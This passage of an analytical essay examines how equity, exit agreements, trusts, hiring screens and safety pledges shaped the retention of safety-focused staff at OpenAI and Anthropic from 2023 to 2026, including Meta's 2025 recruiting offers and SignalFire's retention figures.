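Many observers concluded that the board lost because staff wanted to protect their equity, and the timing supports them. A tender offer for staff shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, was due to close in early December. The buyers, led by Thrive Capital, had not yet sent the money, and Shontell considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. According to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report, equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries that typically started at $300,000.

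Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, but each of them had little financial reason to sign. Suppose an employee stood to lose $1 million if Altman stayed away, and her signature, one of several hundred, raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing was then worth $1,000 to her, which is not much to someone who thinks the board is protecting humanity. But signing also committed her to little, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign".

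Some employees felt peer pressure to sign the letter, and the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, according to the Business Insider report as relayed by Wccftech. The pressure probably grew as more people signed, because once 700 had signed and Altman looked likely to return, the few who had not would have been easy to identify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on long-term safety, was one of them. He has said that there was pressure to sign, and that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent new one.

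Some signatories were loyal to Altman, but others had doubts about him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed even though she found him deceptive at times. She testified in 2026 that he had created chaos among the executives, but that she had wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's company, xAI. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that rallying them around Microsoft was part of her plan to keep them together. On her account, Microsoft's job offer helped OpenAI retain its staff.

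Staff with no view on Altman could also object to how the board had acted. The directors had given no clear reason for dismissing him and had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days. According to the letter, they had also said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position was defensible under the Charter, since OpenAI could fulfil its mission through the work of others. But agreeing to put the mission ahead of their equity did not commit employees to trusting the board's judgement of what the mission required.

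The best evidence about safety-focused staff comes from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety and had joined for the mission. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She gave this explanation more than two years later, when having signed had become embarrassing for a critic of the company, so she may remember her motives as better than they were. Still, her reasoning was sound given what she knew at the time, and it does not depend on how much equity she held.

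The claim that equity defeated the mission is therefore too strong. The tender offer gave staff a common interest in Altman's return and probably led more of them to sign the letter. However, fear of collapse, anger at the board and pressure from colleagues were also reasons to sign, as was concern for safety for those who reasoned as Campbell did. The motives cannot be separated using the 97 percent figure alone. Evidence that employees with nothing to sell signed less often than those with millions in vested units would support the financial explanation, but no such comparison is public.

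### Why legal control was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the board could dismiss Altman. A nonprofit's directors may remove a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk. The directors could also refuse payouts to investors and staff, but they had no power to force employees to keep working there.

OpenAI's value lay largely in people who were free to resign, and Microsoft supplied the computing hardware. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone meant the staff could continue the same work with the same colleagues. An ordinary outside offer takes a researcher away from her team, which is one reason to refuse it. If the team had moved, anyone who stayed behind would have held units in a company with almost no staff. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there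 will be no OpenAI left to govern".

The staff's threat to leave could work even if not all of them wanted to go, as long as the directors thought enough of them might. The Business Insider report suggests that most did not want to go, and some doubted Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay. According to The Irish Times, the board was at first prepared to test whether the staff would leave.

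Even if the directors had won that test, they would have failed by their own standard. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued there without the Charter, the profit cap or a nonprofit board. Closing OpenAI would have protected the public only if it had stopped or slowed the work. The rules bound only the partnership, and the people with the knowledge and ambition to continue the research could leave it. Directors who cared about safety therefore had a reason to give in, much as Campbell had a reason to sign.

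Besley and Ghatak suggested that a board of trustees can commit an employer to its mission. OpenAI's directors had the necessary votes but lacked the confidence of the staff, most of whom knew Altman far better than they knew the board. The directors might have done better had they explained their reasons to senior employees or waited until the tender offer had paid out. But Altman could then have learned of the plan and moved first, and the directors may have doubted that their majority would last.

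Some safety staff did not see the outcome as a return to normal. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

### Exit agreements

Equity also gave OpenAI power over people who had already left. Leavers normally keep their vested equity, but on 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement ran for life, and even acknowledging that it existed violated it (Vox, quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

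Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units, according to a separation letter that Hasnain quotes from Vox's follow-up report. In some cases OpenAI gave them only seven days to accept the documents, according to a copy of that report on North County Cruisers. The company could also block former employees from selling their units, which was nearly as serious a threat as cancellation while OpenAI was private. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

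A departing employee who wanted to speak had to weigh the value of doing so against the equity she might lose, multiplied by the chance that OpenAI would take it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity at risk was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Under the logarithmic utility introduced earlier, losing 85 percent of one's wealth reduces utility by ln(1 / 0.15), or about 1.9. If the same units made up only 20 percent of a colleague's wealth, losing them would reduce utility by ln(1 / 0.8), or about 0.22. The clause thus put the most pressure on employees who had little wealth besides their units.

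OpenAI stated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, according to Futurism. That may well be true, but the clause could pressure departing employees to sign without ever being enforced. They had seven days to decide and could not know whether OpenAI would cancel their equity if they refused, and if they signed, the company had no need to do so.

Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in any document, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that it had been there since 2019, the year OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Vox then published documents showing that Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. They also showed that Altman had signed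 incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled staff equity, and that these gave OpenAI broad power over the units. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a declaration to the court in Musk's case, according to the Fortune report on the twelve former employees.

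On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The clause had stood for five years, but OpenAI reversed course six days after the first report, probably because it was still hiring. Recruits will value their equity less if they learn that the company can cancel it after it vests.

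These agreements also make earlier departures from OpenAI harder to interpret. Someone who left between 2019 and May 2024 and never criticised the company may have been content, or may have been protecting their equity. Colleagues deciding whether to stay had the same difficulty, because the people who could best have told them whether OpenAI was keeping its promises had strong reasons not to.

### Safety staff leave

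Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the same week Vox published its report. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic.

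OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after these exits, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Neowin also lists Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, another team member, among those who had left. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed both over alleged leaks, so their departures are not evidence of whether they wanted to stay.

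In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had left, with about 16 of around 30 remaining. He thought they had given up one by one, without coordinating. Kokotajlo was a former insider and by then a prominent critic, and his estimate depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. In November 2023, 97 percent of all staff had threatened in a letter to leave together, but hardly any did. The safety staff who left over the following months had made no collective threat of their own.

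More staff left after OpenAI told Campbell at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Its members could apply for other jobs at the company, but about half left, including Campbell, who saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. The model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein would predict such departures.

OpenAI's equity therefore did little to retain safety staff who had lost confidence in the company or lost their team. The size of its effect is uncertain because the reports do not include the number of unvested units they gave up. Some may have stayed until a large grant vested. OpenAI completed the delayed tender offer early in 2024, and the cash may have made it easier for some to resign that spring.

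Joshua Achiam, who works on the safe deployment of AI, was among those who stayed, and he testified for OpenAI in 2026. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he confirmed under questioning by Musk's lawyers that his stake was worth more than $10 million. The lawyers were implying that the money had influenced his testimony. It may have, but someone who sincerely thought that OpenAI was handling safety well would also have stayed and held just as large a stake.

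### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. They wanted to take their concerns to boards, regulators and the public without facing retaliation, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Internal Revolt Over Safety and Transparency*. They also asked companies not to punish criticism about risk by interfering with vested equity. They argued that existing whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The Verge Today quotes their statement that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

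All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Seven months earlier, nearly the whole company had signed a letter supporting a chief executive who was likely to return. Few employees would now openly criticise the company he ran, even after OpenAI had promised not to take away vested equity. They still had jobs and unvested units to lose, and they needed their managers' goodwill.

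Kokotajlo, who helped organise the letter, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. His only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Sherwood News suggests the charges lacked detail because the signatories' agreements with OpenAI still prevented them from saying more. Former employees could now call OpenAI reckless without risking their equity, but confidentiality rules could still stop them from revealing what had convinced them. Outsiders who heard only the conclusion had to decide whether to trust the person who had reached it, and Kokotajlo had at least shown that he was willing to lose most of what he owned to speak.

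## Anthropic's trust, hiring screen and safety promises before its listing

Several OpenAI employees who worried about the dangers of AI left in late 2020 to start Anthropic. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that they knew the weaknesses of OpenAI's board and gave their own company a board that answers to shareholders, with a separate trust to choose most of its members. Anthropic also interviews every candidate about values, and in 2023 it promised in writing to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. These measures could make safety-focused staff more willing to stay. But by September 2026 Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, and the trust was short of trustees and directors.

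### How the trust works

Anthropic's charter has included a public purpose from the start, though the wording has changed. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate of incorporation, which gave the purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions name humanity's long-term benefit instead. But as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the trust in 2023, public benefit status only permits directors to put safety before profit. It gives them little reason to do so, since they still answer only to stockholders.

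Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees must pursue a stated aim rather than benefit particular people. It has places for five trustees, who own no equity and are paid only for their time. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which can elect directors but have almost no financial value. At first these shares elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

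Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing so. They can ask the company for information, though it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. The company must also warn them before certain major steps. These include handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

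In December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The trustees cannot do so directly, but the trust would eventually elect most of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, thought something like Altman's removal could happen there too. Anthropic expects the trust to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check a model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it.

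### Empty seats

The first five trustees included two whom critics regarded as AI safety experts: Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Later that year, Stein-Perlman complained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that the trust had replaced neither.

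The trustees who joined later came mostly from government and public policy. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, when two more of the original trustees left. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar stepped down in August to work for Anthropic. That left three trustees for five places as of September 2026: Bernanke, Fontaine and Neil Buddy Shah, who heads a global health charity and is the only remaining founding trustee.

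Kingston, a business ethics professor, thinks the three trustees represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. Mowshowitz likewise calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees can take expert advice, and their main job is to choose directors, not to test models. Still, if safety researchers and managers disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, trustees with no technical background would find it hard to tell who was right.

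Cuéllar's move raises a different concern. Trustees own no shares so that their own wealth does not affect how they judge the company, but a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a hope. Requiring trustees to wait some years before joining the company would remove the temptation.

The trust was also slow to gain its majority on the board. Under the certificate that Stein-Perlman examined, the trust would gain its full powers on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A comment on his analysis put the money raised by November 2024 at $13.7 billion. If all of it counted and the board had made that determination at once, the trust could have claimed its majority by July 2025. By then it had appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive,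 and, in May 2025, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority of the board. That working majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps resigned on 22 May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops described the board. Four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but one of those was empty. The remaining directors could split three to three, in which case the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could restore its majority at any time by filling the seat, so investors and management did not cause the delay, unless they had objected to candidates in private.

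Outsiders disagree even about who the trust's directors are. Loops infers that Chris Liddell, who joined in February 2026, is one of them. Kingston came to think Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. The difference should matter to a safety researcher, because a majority that depended on a co-founder would be much less independent of management.

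### Who can end the trust

Anyone can obtain Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. In 2024, Stein-Perlman read it as requiring a special vote of stockholders and the approval of at least 75 percent of the board to change the trust's rights. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so two loyal to the trust could block a change. The version in force in early October 2026 gave stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed.

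The trust agreement, which sets out how the trust works, is not public. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. They say the required majority grows as the trust gains power, but do not state its size. Loops concludes that this mechanism must be in the trust agreement, since it is not in the certificate. The certificate also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which could limit whom the trust may appoint.

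The size of the required majority determines how many votes it would take to save the trust. If it were 85 percent, stockholders with just over 15 percent of the votes could do so, and the founders and their allies might well hold that much. If it were two thirds, they would need more than a third. For this reason, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called for Anthropic to publish the agreement. A safety researcher weighing an offer from Anthropic could read the certificate but not the agreement, which would show how easily investors could abolish the trust.

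In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) consider the investors' power a strength and call it a "kill switch". Their warning example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

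Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to avoid this outcome because they know investors can remove them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he said the trustees could push the company in a certain direction but would back off if investors strongly objected. He acknowledged that nobody has tested the arrangement.

That is a mixed blessing for safety-focused staff. A trust that investors can tolerate is more likely to survive, and it can still settle many disputes where safety costs little. But investors will object most when a safety decision would cost them a lot, so the trust would be weakest in the cases that most worry safety researchers. Even without the kill switch, trustees who wanted to stop a profitable project would risk employees leaving to continue it elsewhere, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

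### What the trust offers employees

Anthropic did not design the trust for its employees. In explaining why it needed one, the company said that workers, customers and suppliers can bargain with a corporation, but the general public cannot. The trustees must weigh the interests of everyone affected by the company's conduct, including employees. But only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust. The published terms do not require the trustees to hear a researcher whose managers have overruled her.

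The trust can therefore affect her decision to stay mainly by making her more confident that Anthropic will keep to its mission. If Anthropic keeping to its mission were worth $3 million to her, and the trust raised the probability of that from 0.5 to 0.6, the trust would add $300,000 to the value of staying. This is slightly less than the $320,000 minimum annual base salary that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers in August 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). It would not offset a rival's offer of several million dollars, but it might settle a close decision.

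Whether the trust has had any such effect is unknown. Employees who cared about it should have become more confident in April 2026, when it gained a majority, and less confident after Kreps left in May. Monthly figures on departures and accepted job offers, separated by type of work, could show an effect only if nothing else had changed. But Anthropic was also preparing to list in those months, which gave everyone with unvested shares a strong reason to stay, whatever they thought of its trustees.

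### Values and the culture interview

Anthropic tells employees in its values statement that "the mission is what we're all here for", and that a shared purpose lets them act swiftly together instead of being pulled apart by competing goals. People who agree on a goal do need less supervision, but a safety researcher is sometimes useful because she slows her colleagues down. Anthropic also listed a culture in which capability and safety reinforce each other as a core advantage in its draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

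Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Interviewers ask about conflicts between safety and the company's financial interests. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions vary because interviewers work from suggestions, not a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

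Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day. But two former employees told Axios that the question about the stock was not previously part of the interview, and posts on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously about their companies, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025.

Besides selecting people who value the mission, the question could make a costly safety decision easier to carry out. If Anthropic's board stopped a profitable project, employees who had already accepted that they could lose the value of their shares might be less likely to revolt than OpenAI's were in 2023. Even a candidate who answers insincerely has at least heard that a safety decision could make her shares worthless.

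The question is a weak test of sincerity, though, because anyone can say she would accept the loss and nobody will hold her to it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock fell to zero, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike this. A committed person could easily feel the same, for example if she planned to give her shares to charity and the collapse would wipe out the donation. Answers to the question about a past quandary are harder to fake, because the interviewer can ask for details.

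Candidates also have good reason to prepare. Some spend more than $4,000 on coaching, mostly to get through a hard selection process rather than to seem virtuous. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, says a candidate's salary might rise by $200,000. With that raise, coaching would pay for itself within a year if it increased the chance of an offer by only two percentage points, even without equity. Candidates can learn the expected answer to the stock question for free, since Axios and others have published it.

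Suppose, as an invented figure, that 90 percent of committed candidates pass such a screening interview. The share of hires who are committed then depends on the share of uncommitted candidates who pass and the share of applicants who are committed.

| Committed share of applicants | Uncommitted candidates who pass | Committed share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 56% |
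| 20% | 30% | 43% |
| 20% | 70% | 24% |

Coaching moves a company from the first row to the second. A rising share price attracts more people who want the money, which moves the company from the first row to the third. If both happen, only about a quarter of new hires are committed, even though the interview has not changed and committed candidates are still more likely to pass it.

Fast hiring then spreads the effect through the company. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. If all 940 stayed and three quarters of them were committed, but only 24 percent of later hires were, the committed share would have fallen to a third while the number of committed people rose from about 700 to about 1,750. They could therefore lose influence if the company decides by general opinion, or gain it if particular safety teams can block a release.

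Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Axios. All of those employees had passed a culture interview, and many had probably faced the question about the stock. His doubts suggest that the screen lets through people it was meant to exclude. It may still be useful, because without it Anthropic might have hired even more of them. To find out, the company could compare interview scores with what employees did later, such as whether they turned down outside offers or raised safety concerns to their own detriment.

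Giving up pay would be better evidence of a candidate's commitment than what she says. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, so she cannot accept less than the company proposed, as the scientists in Stern's survey in effect did, but she can turn down a better offer elsewhere. Because Anthropic refuses to match rivals' offers, existing staff face the same test, which coaching cannot help them pass.

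### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that people compared this to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The written commitment to pause also gave researchers who feared an unsafe model a reason to join.

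Some employees seem to have seen the policy as a commitment that Anthropic could not easily escape. One longtime critic claimed that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast". This evidence is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the company, and the same few people may have said it repeatedly.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributed the change to competitive pressure and a lack of regulation.

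The serious argument behind the change is that pausing makes sense only when a lab has a large lead or its rivals pause too. If a careful lab is one month ahead of a careless one and pauses for six months, the careless lab leads for five of them, and the public may be in more danger than if nobody had paused. If the careful lab were a year ahead, it could pause for six months and still lead. Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning more widely. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only together with the rest of the industry.

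But competition and weak regulation were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop when stopping had become expensive, which is when such a promise is most valuable. The new condition also requires someone to judge how large the company's lead is. If Anthropic's own leaders and staff make that judgement, their shares give them a motive to see the lead as small. OpenAI's promise to stop competing had a similar weakness, because OpenAI alone would decide when it applied.

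The change gives staff reason to doubt Anthropic's other promises, since the company could rewrite them in the same way. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, so a researcher who read the new version knew what the company would and would not do. Researchers would have been worse off relying on a pledge that management privately meant to ignore. The episode also doesn't show whether a board with a majority of trust-appointed directors would have kept the pledge, because the new policy took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that majority.

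A company that has broken a promise can regain some trust through its later behaviour. Axios mentions two decisions by Anthropic that appeared to put principle before revenue. The company refused a deal that would have given the US military unfettered use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations. But Axios notes that these choices may not have cost Anthropic money overall, since its Claude app reached first place in the US app stores after the dispute with the military. If so, they are little evidence of what the company would do if it had to choose between principle and revenue.

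Little is known about how safety-focused staff reacted to the loss of the pledge. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned the same month, but we can't infer his colleagues' views from one resignation. A low number of resignations wouldn't mean that they approved either, since even a bitterly disappointed employee could have found it very expensive to leave. Between the first policy and its latest private funding round, Anthropic's value rose about 225-fold, though each share gained less because the company issued new ones. Someone who joined in September 2023 on the standard four-year schedule still had about 40 percent of her original grant unvested when the pledge disappeared.

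### Recruiting people to build what they fear

The people who could most sincerely welcome the end of Anthropic's AI ambitions are those who would rather nobody built such systems, yet Anthropic employs them to help build one. This underlies a common objection to safety-minded labs, which is that a public mission attracts talented people who would otherwise have refused the work, and so speeds up the technology they fear. The objection has become harder to dismiss because Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

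Anthropic argues that safety research depends on having the most capable models, which cost so much that only a commercially successful company can build them. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to copy its safety practices to compete. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and business.

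That answer depends partly on who would do the work otherwise. If a safety-focused engineer turned down the job, Anthropic might hire someone almost as skilled who cared less about the risks. If she took the job instead, she would add some caution and hardly speed up development. But if nobody else could do what she does, her refusal would slow development, and joining could do more harm than her caution prevents. Rivals' very large offers suggest that they consider some researchers extremely hard to replace, and the argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest for those researchers.

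It also depends on whether Anthropic influences its rivals more than they influence it. The race to the top requires other companies to adopt Anthropic's safety practices, and the first Responsible Scaling Policy led others in the field to publish their own versions. But Anthropic later gave up its pledge to pause, partly because of competition from rivals. A researcher who joined in 2023 because she expected Anthropic to change its rivals has reason to reconsider, even if she still trusts her colleagues and believes in the mission.

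## Meta's offers of 2025 and the published retention figures

Anthropic's refusal to match rivals' offers was hardest to keep up in the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Some turned him down, and Dario Amodei credited Anthropic's mission. Retention rates that a venture capital firm had published in May seemed to support him.

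### What Meta offered and who accepted

The largest and least certain of the reported offers went to Andrew Tulloch. Meta reportedly offered him $1.5 billion over at least six years, or up to $250 million a year, to leave Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Tulloch refused in the summer of 2025, and Meta disputed the figure. In *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, MacLellan (2025) reports that multiple unnamed sources confirmed other offers, including signing bonuses of $100 million and annual packages worth at least as much. She contacted Tulloch and several others who had reportedly refused, but none agreed to talk. Meta very probably made nine-figure offers, since rival chief executives responded to them in public, but the exact terms come from unnamed sources.

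Stock options increased the value of many of the offers, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Options vest over years and can lose value, so a fair comparison between a $100 million package and a candidate's current job counts only what she expects to receive from each over the same period.

By August, Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had previously worked at Meta for years. Sam Altman conceded that Meta had hired a "few great people" from OpenAI but claimed that none of OpenAI's best had gone, according to TechRepublic. He had good reason to say so, because OpenAI's remaining staff would hear it. Meta announced a hiring freeze in its AI division before the end of August.

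The reports do not give the number of people Meta approached at each lab, so readers cannot calculate what share refused. Two acceptances at Anthropic would mean a refusal rate of 80% if Zuckerberg made ten offers there, but 50% if he made four. Meta may also have concentrated on people it expected to accept. The reports also do not mention whether Pobar, Bakhtin or anyone who refused worked on safety.

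Rivals could also hire from a leading lab for much less than $100 million per person. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft hired around two dozen people from DeepMind and reportedly offers top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock when competition is strong. Far more employees are likely to get an offer of that size than one of $100 million, and a preference for one lab's mission could still decide whether they accept the smaller offer.

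### Refusing to match, and paying to keep people

Amodei gave fairness as his reason for not matching Meta's offers. He said that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name", you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He added that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission, and that some of his employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg.

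Refusing to match offers also saves Anthropic money. If it gave one researcher $100 million to stay and then paid 49 equally skilled colleagues the same, it would spend $5 billion. If it paid only her, the others would learn that the best way to get a rise was to get an offer from Meta. A company without a public mission could refuse to match for the same reasons. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, also said she would not match such offers and could not imagine paying nine figures to hire one person. The policy is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's commitment to its mission. The decisions its staff made when they knew that no counteroffer would come are more informative, but only Anthropic knows how many of them had an offer to consider.

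According to MacLellan, Altman also said that he would not match poaching offers. Earlier that year, OpenAI had made large counteroffers to try to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) relays a Reuters report that these counteroffers included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more. The sums come from press reports, not from OpenAI. They do not contradict Altman, because they date from before Meta's campaign and a counteroffer can fall well short of the rival's bid.

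The extra equity probably mattered more than the bonus, because staff who left would forfeit any that had not vested. In these cases a rival with safety in its name was attracting people, and OpenAI used money to keep them. Amodei described the reverse, in which Anthropic relied on its mission and its rival offered money. Neither lab has published how many people its approach kept.

### Two reasons to turn down $100 million

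Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, talked to researchers who had received large offers. He told MacLellan that many of them owned equity in a smaller, younger company and thought their stake might one day be worth more than the offer. Others said, sincerely in Agrawal's view, that they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilisation.

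Anthropic's rise in value shows how well the financial bet could pay. Mint put the company's valuation at $170 billion in August 2025, and its most recent private round valued it at $900 billion. Ignoring the new shares issued in between, $19 million in unvested equity held by a researcher at the time of Meta's campaign would have grown to about $100 million. She would have lost nothing by turning down a single payment of $100 million, even before counting her salary. She could not have known this in advance, but she could have thought it likely enough to take the risk.

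Someone with millions in unvested shares could therefore refuse an offer because they believe in the mission, because they are confident in the share price, or both. Refusals by people with almost nothing to forfeit would be much better evidence of belief in the mission. Reports of the 2025 offers don't include anyone's unvested holdings.

Two academics who commented on the offers thought mission mattered mainly when pay was roughly comparable. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture never makes up for poor pay. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when pay packages differ by less than an order of magnitude. This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which the mission is worth a fixed sum to a worker. A worker who turned down an offer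 worth ten times her expected earnings, with her equity counted in those earnings, would be an exception, but no report documents such a case.

### SignalFire's retention rates

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers for its investments, published the retention figures that writers most often cite as evidence that Anthropic's mission retains staff. It put the share of hires still at the company after two years at 80 percent for Anthropic, 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta.

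TechRepublic dates the Anthropic hires to between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan described them as hired over the previous two years, which cannot be right, because none of them would have completed a second year. The error makes the figure seem more current than it is. People who joined Anthropic before early 2023 were joining a small company with an uncertain future, and may well have been unusually committed to its mission. Most of its current staff arrived after 2024, so the 80 percent figure does not measure their retention.

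SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles and warned that some contain mistakes or incomplete dates. Profiles can also be out of date. When TechRepublic reported that Pobar and Bakhtin had gone to Meta, neither had updated his public profile, so anyone relying on profiles would still have counted both as Anthropic staff. If such delays are equally common at every lab, they raise every retention rate without changing the labs' ranking. But people who join a direct competitor may wait longer to update their profiles.

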